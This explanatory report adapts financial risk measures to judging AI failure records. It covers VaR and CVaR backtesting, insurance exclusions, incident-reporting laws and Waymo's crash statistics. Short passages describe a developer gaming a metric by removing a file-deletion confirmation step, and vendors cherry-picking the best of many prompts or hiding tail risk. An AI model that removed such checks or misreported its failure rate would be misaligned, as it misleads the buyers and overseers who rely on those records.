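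Regret is the hardest to measure. Chakraborty's example is a system that recommends either watching a slow-growing cancer or treating it early. If a patient's cancer progresses under observation, nobody can see what early treatment would have achieved. Even with perfect information about outcomes, good decisions can have high regret. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will progress, late treatment has a loss of 10, and unnecessary treatment has a loss of 1. Watching everyone gives a total loss of 500, and treating everyone gives 950. If no test can identify the 50 in advance, watching everyone is the better policy, but its regret is still 500 because the best decision in hindsight would have been to treat only those 50. Total regret also grows with the number of patients, so a busy hospital would reach a fixed limit sooner than a quiet one using the same system.

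Chakraborty acknowledges that clinical data are sparse and often incomplete, and that financial methods need careful adaptation. Extra checks might also fall mostly on already disadvantaged patient groups, which raises a concern about fairness.

An important advantage of setting a limit on CVaR instead of calculating a ratio is that small improvements elsewhere can't compensate for severe failures. If system B gained 5 instead of 3 in its good months, its Sharpe ratio would nearly double, from 0.32 to 0.61, although its bad month would be just as bad. Abhishek and colleagues recommend using CVaR to exclude models above a chosen tolerance instead of ranking them all. With a tolerance of 4 on their scale, five of their 11 language models would pass, but only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro have confidence intervals entirely below the limit, so a buyer would have to decide what to do about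 the other three.

### When errors cost money directly

Investment measures fit best when an AI system's errors have a monetary cost. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, which tests how well language models predict events that people bet on at Kalshi, an American prediction market. A contract there pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. The researchers simulated a $1 bet in each market on the side that was better value according to the model's forecast.

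None of the 23 models and variants tested on 1,367 events broke even. About three-quarters of the events were in sports, and all had ended before October 11, 2025. Average payouts per dollar ranged from 81 cents for Llama 4 Scout to 98 cents for Claude Opus 4.1, though for seven models the 95% interval included $1. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of what current ones would earn.

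More accurate forecasts don't always make more money. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an event has a true probability of 60% and a contract on it costs 50 cents. One model predicts 45% and another predicts 90%. The 45% forecast is closer to the true probability, but it leads the user to bet against the event and lose 10 cents per contract on average. The 90% forecast is much too high, but it leads the user to bet on the event and earn an average of 10 cents per contract.

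Exaggerated confidence becomes dangerous when the stakes aren't fixed. Suppose a model always claims to be certain but is right 99% of the time, and users bet on its answers at even odds. Separate $1 bets would return $1.98 each on average. A user who believed that claim and staked all their money each time would have a 63% chance of losing it all within 100 bets, even though the model's error rate is the same.

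Yang and colleagues also calculated Sharpe ratios, using a benchmark of not betting, which leaves the user with $1. All the ratios were negative, which makes the ranking misleading. If two systems each lose 10 cents per dollar on average, a standard deviation of $1 gives a Sharpe ratio of −0.10 and a standard deviation of $2 gives −0.05, so the more erratic system ranks higher.

This may explain why Claude Opus 4.1, which had the smallest average loss (1.8 cents), ranked 14th by Sharpe ratio, while OpenAI's o3 lost 4.1 cents on average and ranked first. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about $3.13 for o3 and $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.1. The figure for Claude looks too low because its average payout has one of the wider confidence intervals. The two sets of results may therefore not cover the same bets. When every system does worse than the benchmark, the average loss and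 the size of the largest losses are a better basis for comparison than the Sharpe ratio.

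## Why is an AI failure record hard to compare with a financial record?

The gains and losses in a trading record can be added together because each is an amount of money, belongs to one owner and has a price by the end of the day. AI failures usually lack all three properties. Careful counting can partly make up for this, and banks' methods for checking their risk forecasts work better for AI than investors' ratios do. The financial loss most like an AI failure is an operational loss, such as a payment sent to the wrong account. In 2017, international bank regulators decided that banks should stop using their own models of operational losses to set their capital, starting some years later.

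### One patient's gain and another's injury

A fund that loses $1 million on Monday and gains $2 million on Tuesday is $1 million richer. Suppose a hospital's scheduling tool saves 10,000 patients five minutes each but delays treatment for one patient, who dies. The saved minutes don't compensate that patient, but a measure based on a cumulative record, such as maximum drawdown, would still count those minutes as a recovery from the loss.

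Harm can be roughly priced, but that doesn't justify subtracting one person's gain from another's injury. Courts award damages for injuries, and governments decide which road barriers to build by putting a money value on small reductions in the risk of death. But a road barrier changes a small risk that most drivers share. If an AI system saves some patients five minutes each and its failure kills another patient, the benefit and the harm fall on different people.

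An evaluator can avoid the problem by leaving gains out of the failure record and reporting each severity class separately. The record then no longer shows whether the tool is worth having, so a buyer needs a separate description of its benefits.

### Failures that surface late or never

Anyone can look up a share's last closing price, but an AI system's mistakes have no market price. Outcomes can also be slow to confirm, and staff in the hospitals Kopanitsa studied sometimes needed eight weeks to do so.

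Banks have a milder version of this problem, because some of their assets rarely trade. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international rules for bank capital, a day counts against a bank if either its profit or its risk forecast can't be calculated. An AI operator could likewise count every case with no recorded outcome as a failure. If 1% of cases are known failures and another 3% have no recorded outcome, the failure rate is between 1% and 4%, and the operator would have to report 4%. This is harsh, but it removes any advantage from losing records. The rule doesn't help with a failure that staff wrongly recorded as a success, which only an audit of apparent successes can find.

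### No risk-free alternative

The Sharpe ratio usually measures an investment's gains over the return on short-term government debt, which investors can buy if they don't want to take risks. Users of AI have no such neutral choice, so how good a system's failure record looks depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a triage tool misses 3 emergencies per 1,000 patients. It does better than the nurses, who miss 4, but worse than the hospital's previous model, which missed 2. If the real alternative is to see patients in order of arrival, which would miss 20, the tool does much better.

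Investors also choose benchmarks, and a fund manager can pick a flattering one. But the usual risk-free benchmarks have similar returns, while the alternatives to an AI system can differ enough to turn a gain into a loss. The choice matters less if the evaluator runs every realistic alternative on the same cases and publishes each one's failures. A hospital can test the nurse and the old model this way, but it could hardly justify leaving patients untriaged for comparison.

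### Copies that fail together and models that change

Investors reduce risk by holding many assets. If each of *n* assets has a standard deviation of σ and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

σ × √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*).

If the return on each asset has standard deviation σ, the average return on 100 independent assets has a standard deviation of 0.10σ. With a correlation of 0.2 between assets, it is 0.46σ, and adding more assets cannot bring it below about 0.45σ. Failures among copies of one AI model may be much more correlated, since the copies share weaknesses and receive the same faulty updates.

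Shares also fall together in a crash, so the difference from AI failures is one of degree. Funds respond by adding other kinds of assets, and a company could similarly use models from several developers. That works only if the models fail on different cases, which the company would have to measure. It would have to measure the same thing for agents that check each other's work.

Financial analysts often scale risk over time by the square root of the number of periods. If monthly losses have a standard deviation of 10, the standard deviation of yearly losses is √12 × 10, or about 35. The rule assumes that the months are uncorrelated and that the process producing the losses stays the same. If one undetected fault in an AI system drives the losses in all twelve months, the yearly figure is 120. If the developer replaces the model in June, losses from the first half of the year may be a poor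 guide to losses in the second.

Banks have the same difficulty because they trade all the time. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that a bank's portfolio can change so much over several days that comparing a forecast for that period with the actual result would probably mean little. The committee therefore tests one-day forecasts. An AI operator could likewise use short periods and start a new record for each version, but frequent updates would leave every record short.

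### How banks check value at risk

Every day, a bank forecasts its 99% value at risk (VaR), the loss it should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. Over 250 trading days, an accurate forecast produces 2.5 exceptions on average. Supervisors sort the number of exceptions into three bands, and the band affects a multiplier in the bank's capital requirement.

The first two columns below come from the rules. The other columns are derived from the committee's probability table and show how often a forecast would fall in each band, depending on how often losses actually exceed it.

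| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Exceeded on 1% of days (accurate) | On 2% | On 3% | On 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green: 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| Amber: 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| Red: 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 80.5% |

If a bank's losses exceed the forecast twice as often as they should, it still has a 44% chance of a green result. Lowering the boundary to catch such banks would penalise more of the banks whose forecasts are accurate. The Basel Committee says that no single threshold keeps both the number of inaccurate banks passed and the number of accurate banks penalised low, which is why it uses an amber band. Supervisors respond to an amber result by asking for more information, and the bank has to explain in writing every loss that exceeded the forecast.

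The bank also counts exceptions in two ways, once using its actual profit or loss and once using the profit or loss it would have had if it had kept the previous day's positions unchanged. The higher count applies. Comparing the counts helps separate a bad forecast from the effects of trading during the day.

#### An equivalent check for an AI system

The same method could work for a hospital's triage tool. Suppose the tool sees 40 patients a day and wrongly sends 1% of them to the back of the queue when they need urgent care. More than 99% of days have at most two of these failures, so the daily VaR is 2. Days with three or more should occur about twice in 250 days. If the failure rate doubles to 2%, they should occur about 11 times, which is usually enough for the red band.

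To run this check, the hospital would need a forecast filed before each day begins, a loss for every case or a random sample, a rule for missing outcomes, and a record of which version was running. The approved version of the model corresponds to yesterday's unchanged positions, and the hospital could run it silently on today's patients. Comparing its failures with those of the live service would show how much of a change in failures came from updates and staff overrides. This comparison is much harder for an agent, because a second version can't repeat an action the live one has already taken, such as cancelling a flight.

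Counting exceptions also ignores their size. A bank could lose ten times its VaR on four days in a year and stay in the green band. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026) note in *On E-Backtesting* that newer Basel guidelines measure risk by expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR). The check on bank-wide models still uses VaR, partly because CVaR is harder to check.

### Why CVaR needs VaR beside it

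Suppose two vendors forecast the same risk measure for a system, and a buyer wants to reward the more accurate forecast. The buyer needs a score that is lowest on average when the forecast equals the true value. Statisticians call a measure elicitable if such a score exists.

The wrong scoring method can rank a useless forecast above an informed one. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) describes a simulation in which one forecaster knew exactly how volatile the next value would be and another always predicted a number close to zero. The second forecaster had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 compared with 0.97. The problem is greater for AI failures because most days have no severe failure, so a constant forecast of zero would usually be right.

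VaR has a suitable score. At 99%, each unit by which the loss exceeds the forecast adds 0.99 to the score, and each unit by which it falls short adds 0.01. Gneiting proved that CVaR has no suitable score. For example, system F has a loss of 10 on every case, and system G has a loss of 100 on 0.1% of cases and none on the rest. Both have a CVaR of 10 at 99%, so a suitable score for CVaR would have its lowest average at a forecast of 10 for each system. The same would be true for a service that sends half its cases to each system, because its average score is the average of theirs. But the worst 1% of the service's cases consists of 0.05% with a loss of 100 and 0.95% with a loss of 10, so its CVaR is 14.5.

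Some people took this as a reason to prefer VaR. Then *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2015) proved that VaR and CVaR can be scored as a pair, under conditions that risk managers can usually meet. In the example, F's VaR is 10 and G's is 0, so the pairs differ and the contradiction disappears. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014), which started from this dispute, accepts that the argument against CVaR no longer holds.

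For a VaR forecast *z* and a positive CVaR forecast *r*, one such score is

ln *r* + (*z* + max(*L* − *z*, 0) / (1 − α)) / *r*.

For the first 10,000 cases of the worked example, the true VaR and CVaR at 99.9% are 10 and 55. Forecasting those values gives an average score of 5.01, where lower is better. Keeping VaR at 10 but forecasting a CVaR of 30 gives 5.23, and forecasting 100 gives 5.16. A vendor therefore can't expect to improve its score by understating or exaggerating the tail.

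### What sequential tests of expected shortfall add

A score compares two forecasts, but a regulator often has only one and wants to know whether it is too low. Oestmann and Dickhaus explain a sequential test by Wang, Wang and Ziegel that uses the same kind of betting as the monitoring methods for failure rates. For each case, the test calculates

*e* = max(*L* − *z*, 0) / ((1 − α)(*r* − *z*)).

If the VaR forecast is right and the CVaR forecast is high enough, *e* averages at most 1, so a gambler who bets on high values can't expect to gain. In the worked example, *e* is 90 / (0.001 × 45) = 2,000 for a catastrophic failure and 0 for everything else. With 5 catastrophic failures in 10,000 cases, the average is 1, and with 10 it is 2. The regulator rejects the forecast once the gambler has multiplied the original stake by 20, which limits the chance of ever rejecting a good forecast to 5%.

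The regulator can check the result every day, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) adds that the test allows losses to depend on each other. The test also doesn't penalize cautious forecasts, since a higher CVaR forecast makes *e* smaller. *Bet on Features* (2026) describes a similar one-sided test for VaR and shows how to add a second bet to detect overly cautious forecasts. A hospital might want that version if a vendor's exaggerated risk forecasts were sending too many cases to staff.

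These tests need a lot of data because only losses beyond VaR are informative. Even if the gambler knew that catastrophic failures in the worked example had doubled, they would need at least 15,500 cases on average to reach 20 times the stake. For normally distributed bank losses, Oestmann and Dickhaus find that a test with the same threshold needs 84 days of data to have an 80% chance of catching forecasts that are half the true risk. If the forecasts are only 10% too low, it needs 2,861 days, or more than 11 years. With heavier tails, even 6,000 days (about 24 years) were too few. Few AI models will stay in service that long, so operators would need a large number of cases in a shorter time.

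*E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (Wang and Yu, 2026) removes the need for a VaR forecast, which would help if a vendor published only CVaR. But its methods assume either that losses are independent with an unchanging distribution or that they follow a standard model of market volatility, and losses from a faulty software update fit neither assumption.

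### Raising a ratio without improving the system

A fund can raise its Sharpe ratio by selling insurance against a market crash. It collects small, regular premiums, and its returns look high and steady until the crash comes. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) works out the best way to do this with options, contracts that can provide such insurance. The same group's *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007) found that gaming can substantially affect popular performance measures even when trading is expensive.

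An AI developer could get the same effect by removing a safety check. Suppose an agent asks for confirmation before it deletes files, and its gain over the old software averages 1 per task with a standard deviation of 1. Without the confirmation step it is faster and gains 1.5 per task, but once in 5,000 tasks it destroys a customer's data, a loss of 5,000. Its true average gain is 0.5 and its true Sharpe ratio is about 0.007. But 82% of 1,000-task records would contain no such loss, and in those the faster agent would usually have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.5, compared with 1.0 for the safer one. A team that picks the version with the better record will therefore usually pick the dangerous one, even without intending to hide the risk.

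The 2007 paper describes a measure that, under certain conditions, managers can't manipulate. It resembles a utility function averaged over the whole history of returns, so one severe loss lowers the score more than many small losses that add up to the same amount. The faster agent would still score well on this measure if its record were short.

#### The best of many trials

Another way to get a good ratio is to try many strategies and report the best. Suppose a vendor tests 100 system prompts on 1,000 cases each, and every prompt has a true failure rate of 1%. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one prompt will have three failures or fewer. The vendor could then advertise a failure rate of 0.3% or less, which would accurately describe that one test.

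*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) corrects a Sharpe ratio for this kind of selection and for returns that aren't normally distributed. According to a summary by the investment association CAIA, the correction requires the number of independent trials, how much their ratios varied and the length of the record. Harvey (2013) proposes a similar "haircut" for reported ratios. Both methods need the number of trials, which an outsider can't learn from the winning result.

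The simplest correction divides the allowed error by the number of candidate systems tried. After 10,000 cases without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. If the vendor chose that system from 100 candidates, the 5% error allowance becomes 0.05%, and the bound rises to 7.6 in 10,000. The correction is unnecessary if the vendor tests the chosen system once on new cases and doesn't go back and choose again.

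Heavy tails are a separate problem. KUST Review's *Is Wall Street misreading its favorite risk metric?* reports a finding by Porcu, López de Prado and others that the usual formulas for a Sharpe ratio's uncertainty can fail when extreme events are frequent. When the formula is wrong, collecting a longer record does not correct the confidence interval.

### Operational risk is a closer match

Banks also lose money through fraud, software crashes, mistaken payments and fines for misconduct. They call this operational risk, and it has much more in common with AI failure than a share price does. These losses have no gains to offset them, many surface late, and a few very large ones make up much of the total.

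The Basel rules of 2004 let large banks use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against these losses. A typical model simulated the number of losses in a year, *N*, then drew a size for each and added them up:

annual loss = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X*ₙ, with *n* = *N*.

After many simulated years, the bank read off the total that 99.9% of them did not exceed.

The worked example shows how imprecise this method can be. Suppose the system handles 10,000 cases a year at the first-period rates and failures are independent. The expected annual loss is 730, and the 99.9% figure is about 1,560. But the rate of catastrophic failures comes from only five events, and its 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 11.7 a year. Across that range, the 99.9% figure varies from about 920 to 2,600. The result is this uncertain even though the example caps the loss from each failure at 100. Bank losses have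 no such cap, so a bank also had to guess the size of losses it had never seen.

Banks filled the gaps with other banks' losses and with scenarios written by experts, and different choices gave very different results. In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed withdrawing the models, citing their complexity and the difficulty of comparing banks that modelled their losses so differently. In its December 2017 summary of the final reforms, the Committee added that some banks had held too little capital to cover the operational losses they suffered around the financial crisis, and that losses from misconduct and poor controls were hard to model.

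The replacement is a formula based on the size of the bank's business and its average losses over the previous ten years, although national regulators can leave out the loss history. The committee stopped relying on banks' estimates of the extreme tail but still requires them to record losses. Banks have to note when each event happened, when they discovered it and when they entered it in their accounts. An AI operator could use the first two dates to measure how long it takes to discover its failures.

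AI developers have one advantage over banks, which is that they can run a model a million times on test cases, while a bank can't repeat a fraud to see how often it succeeds. This makes the frequency of known failures easier to estimate, but it doesn't show how much harm an unfamiliar failure would cause.

### What insurers cover and exclude

An insurance premium puts a price on the risk of failure, so a developed insurance market could supply some of the pricing information that AI failure records lack. In 2025 and 2026, however, many insurers preferred to avoid the risk.

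Older policies often cover AI losses without mentioning AI, which the industry calls silent coverage. In examples from Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), a cyber or property policy might pay if an AI failure at a logistics company disrupts its supply chain, and a policy for directors might cover investor lawsuits over exaggerated statements about AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are now replacing this ambiguity with explicit terms, which exclude AI losses more often than they cover them.

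Many American insurers build their policies from standard forms written by ISO, part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them, along with a broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley:

| Exclusion | Type of policy | What it removes |
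|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury from generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage from generative AI |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors and officers, professional errors, fiduciary liability | Liability from any use or development of AI, including failure to spot AI content made by others |

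The ISO definition of generative AI covers any system trained on data that can create "content or responses", according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A shop's chatbot that tells a customer to mix two dangerous cleaning products clearly fits. A model that gives a boiler a low risk score before it explodes may not, although an insurer could argue that a score is a response. Two failures that cause the same injuries could therefore have different insurance cover, depending on the type of model.

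Nobody yet knows how many policies contain these exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. No leading court case has settled what the exclusions mean. Some insurers may also charge for the risk instead of excluding it.

Lawsuits are a poor substitute for a failure record. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher in which AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% from 2021 to 2025. The categories it lists are patents (11.9% of cases), copyright (11.2%) and personal injuries such as misuse of data (10.2%). Many of these disputes concern how companies built their systems or used people's data, and would exist even if the systems never made a mistake. The growth figure also isn't adjusted for the use of AI, which grew rapidly over the same years.

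#### Guarantees of performance

In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurers at Lloyd's of London would back policies, developed by the start-up Armilla, that cover legal claims when an AI tool underperforms. In Armilla's example, a policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

A fall of that size is easy to verify. Suppose the trigger is a measured accuracy below 90% on 200 randomly chosen cases. A chatbot that is still 95% accurate would set it off about 0.1% of the time, and one that had fallen to 85% about 97%. But the trigger would miss a chatbot that stays at 95% while its few errors become far more dangerous.

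Vendors can also offer guarantees themselves, usually a refund. Suppose a customer pays $100,000 a year for a system with a 2% annual chance of a $5 million failure. The customer's expected loss is $100,000 a year, but a promise to refund the fee after a failure is worth only $2,000 a year on average. A vendor that hides the risk therefore keeps 98% of its fees on average. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves a related result for investment funds. Managers with no skill can capture a sizable part of the fees meant for skilled ones, even if clients postpone payment, reclaim bonuses or impose penalties.

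An insurer that covers large AI losses can face many claims at once if its customers rely on the same model. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it pays about $10 million a year and rarely more than $20 million. If all the companies rely on one model and fail together, it pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the model fails. The insurer would then have to hold far more capital, and a premium based on a few years without a failure would be much too low.

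## What is reported now, and what should a report contain?

Current laws mostly require companies to report individual severe events. They usually don't require companies to report the number of uses, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. The best public record is for automated driving, because American operators must report crashes and one of them, Waymo, also chooses to publish its mileage. Operators of other AI systems could fit comparable figures on one page, but they would need to find out what happened in more cases. They would also risk looking worse than rivals who look less hard for failures.

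### Legal duties in late 2026

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires them to notify national authorities of serious incidents. The Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, delayed the Act's high-risk duties until December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

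In the United States, the duty to report depends on the product. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports under a Standing General Order. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies its general medical device rules to devices that use AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the largest AI models.

| Duty | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Is it public? | Must it give exposure? |
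|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority | Not routinely | No |
| NHTSA order | Crash with an injury, or with damage above a threshold | 5 days for severe crashes, monthly for others | NHTSA | Yes | No |
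| FDA device reporting | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if repeated | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed | FDA | Yes | No |
| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary | No |

New York's RAISE Act also covers developers of the largest models. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives them 72 hours to report an incident to the state.

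These laws set very different thresholds for reporting. Suppose a triage tool sends a stroke patient home and the patient dies. If the tool is a medical device, its manufacturer must report the death to the FDA. California's law would probably not apply, because it mainly covers catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a few smaller events, such as a developer losing control of a model that then injures someone.

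The deadlines generally run from the day the company learns of the event, so a company that doesn't look for failures may never have a deadline to meet. If a failure happens on March 1 and the company discovers it on July 1, a report on July 16 meets a 15-day deadline, even though it comes 137 days after the failure.

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers plan how they will monitor an AI device's performance after release. In September 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure performance in real use. Neither document requires anyone to publish a failure rate.

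### Waymo's crash rates

NHTSA's order makes operators report crashes but not miles. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate other companies' crash rates per mile. Matching Waymo's miles to its crashes can also require estimation. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*, a 2026 insurance paper, estimated the miles for its study period by interpolating between Waymo's announcements.

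Waymo runs a driverless taxi service in five American urban areas. Waymo's Safety Impact page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. It compares crashes on ordinary streets with a human benchmark for the same areas and leaves out freeways. The rates below are per million miles, and they include crashes that were other drivers' fault:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | 95% interval | Human benchmark | Reduction |
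|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 0.67 | 0.58–0.78 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 0.23–0.37 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.002–0.03 | 0.21 | 95% |

The crash counts follow from Waymo's percentages. For example, a 94.8% reduction that amounts to 55 fewer crashes implies 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. The intervals come from the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses, which treats crashes as independent.

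The estimated reduction in serious injuries is therefore based on only three crashes. If the human benchmark is exactly right, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The small count makes the size of the benefit uncertain, but even an 85% reduction would be a large improvement.

Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim that its cars are "more than 10 times safer" than the average human driver. The claim holds for serious injuries, where the human rate is about 19 times Waymo's, but not for injuries of any kind, where the human rate is between five and six times Waymo's.

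Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough miles to judge deaths separately. When it was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* estimated that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average American driver. At its mileage in the second quarter of 2026, Waymo would cover the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation in about 16 months, but that calculation assumes no deaths over that distance.

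#### One quarter at a time

Waymo's page pools all its driverless miles to date, including those driven by older software. The company says dividing the record would leave too few crashes to draw conclusions. That is true, but pooling also means the headline figure would change slowly if a new version were worse.

Waymo's previous edition ended in March 2026, so subtracting it from the June edition leaves one quarter, with 50.7 million miles. Airbags opened in about 14 crashes that quarter, or 0.28 per million miles, with an interval of 0.15 to 0.46. The earlier rate was 0.30, so the data show no sign of a change. But if the rate had doubled to 0.60 that quarter, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 78%.

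The number of serious-injury crashes stayed at three, so the quarter apparently added none. The rule of three puts the rate for that quarter below 0.06 per million miles, which is still well below the human benchmark. However, Waymo needs a police report before it can put a crash in this category and marks the case as "unknown" until it gets one, so the quarter's total could rise later.

The benchmark can change too. Between the two editions, the benchmark injury rate for human drivers in San Francisco fell from 7.25 to 6.71 per million miles. Waymo weights the benchmark by where its cars drive, so the rate can fall when the cars spend more time in safer areas, even if human drivers are no safer. Waymo (2025) publishes release notes that explain changes in its data and methods, and every operator should do the same.

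#### Independent checks and criticism

IIHS, which insurers fund, ran its own comparison using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports, crashes off public roads and crashes in which the automation was off. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. Of the 736 crashes, 22% passed that test, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car without a driver.

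Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, or roughly 59% to 75% fewer if sampling error in Waymo's count is the only uncertainty. It had 81% fewer injury crashes, which closely matches Waymo's own figure. The results varied by city:

| City | Police-reportable crashes compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer |
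| San Francisco | 35% fewer |
| Austin (small sample) | 4% more |

Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, far more than the 35% above. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each other. Anyone who quotes either figure should say which outcome it measures.

The human benchmark also has to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the benchmark to match. Without that correction, the benchmark for injuries would be 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, instead of 82%.

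Other critics question whom Waymo should be compared with. The average human driver may be drunk, tired or in an old car, while a taxi company's realistic alternative is a professional driver. Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, quotes a report by Impact NYC that compares Waymo with New York's for-hire fleet. The report found fewer injury crashes for Waymo but a significantly higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death. Miller thinks the second finding is wrong. Professional drivers are a reasonable benchmark, but a comparison based on only three serious Waymo crashes could easily be misleading.

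The claim also applies only to the conditions in which the cars drive. Analysts caution that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo says the cities where it operates have little snow.

### What the federal crash files can and can't show

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines the types of crashes automated cars have instead of their crash rate, so it doesn't need mileage data and can include every operator. The study combined 3,773 federal filings into 2,668 incidents and used a language model to classify each description. It compared the driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of crashes of human-driven vehicles.

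Single-vehicle crashes made up 0.19 to 0.56 times as large a share of the automated cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the range was 0.23 to 0.46. These results help show where automated cars differ from human drivers, but they can't show which crashes less, because the shares would stay the same if every kind of crash became ten times as common.

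Waymo's smallest improvement on the human benchmark is in front-to-rear crashes, which account for 88 of its 183 injury crashes. Their rate is 48% below the benchmark, compared with 96% below for crashes at intersections. In the more severe rear-end crashes that Jang studied, other vehicles hit the automated car about eight times as often as it hit them. Many of Waymo's rear-end crashes are therefore probably other drivers' mistakes, although abrupt braking by the automated car could contribute to some.

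The same files contain several traps for anyone who uses them to compare operators:

- Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who searched only for "None" would find 456 crashes, of which 455 were Waymo's. Including remote operators raises the total to 576.
- Companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. If any tow counts as a sign of severity, reversing crashes look 10.3 times as common among automated cars as among human drivers. If only a tow of the other vehicle counts, there are no severe reversing crashes at all.
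- About 52% of the driverless crashes involved a car with nobody in it. Injuries occurred in 28% of the severe automated crashes and 66% of the human ones, but Jang attributes about 42% of that gap to empty cars.

Whether to correct for empty cars depends on the question. A city that wants fewer injuries can count the absence of a driver as a benefit. Someone who wants to know how well the software drives needs outcomes that don't depend on passengers. Waymo notes that its airbags open whether or not the car is occupied, and the reduction in airbag crashes is similar to the reduction in injuries.

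Operators' descriptions can also leave out important facts. Jang used the language model to classify, from the description alone, whether each crash was serious enough to report to the police. The model classified 17.9% of the crashes in which an airbag had opened as not serious enough, because the description never mentioned the airbag. Form fields are therefore a safer basis for counts than free text.

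#### Adjusting for miles can remove an apparent trend

Pan and colleagues also used the Californian reports of cars leaving autonomous mode, known as disengagements, to test whether four companies improved over two years. Their model is

expected events in month *t* = miles in month *t* × exp(α + β*t*),

where α sets a company's starting rate and β is its monthly trend. A negative β means fewer events per mile over time.

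| Company | Events | Change in events per mile, each month |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | +0.8% |

A fall of 7% a month compounds to 58% over a year. The trends for Cruise and Pony AI are too large to be attributed to chance, but Waymo's is not. The standard Poisson model assumes that the variance of the monthly counts equals their mean, but the variance of Waymo's counts was about twice their mean. Allowing for this raised the standard error of Waymo's trend from 0.011 to 0.016, so a slight monthly rise is also consistent with the data. Pan and colleagues recommend that a company in this position keep monitoring and not report progress.

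A disengagement isn't a crash, and its frequency depends on company policy as well as on the software. A cautious safety driver adds to the count by taking over early, while a dangerous manoeuvre isn't counted if nobody takes over. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies chose their own routes and test conditions, and that California never intended the reports as a ranking.

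### Incident databases without exposure

For most other AI systems, the public record consists of incident databases and companies' own announcements. The number of reports in a database is

reports = failure rate × exposure × share of failures that somebody reports.

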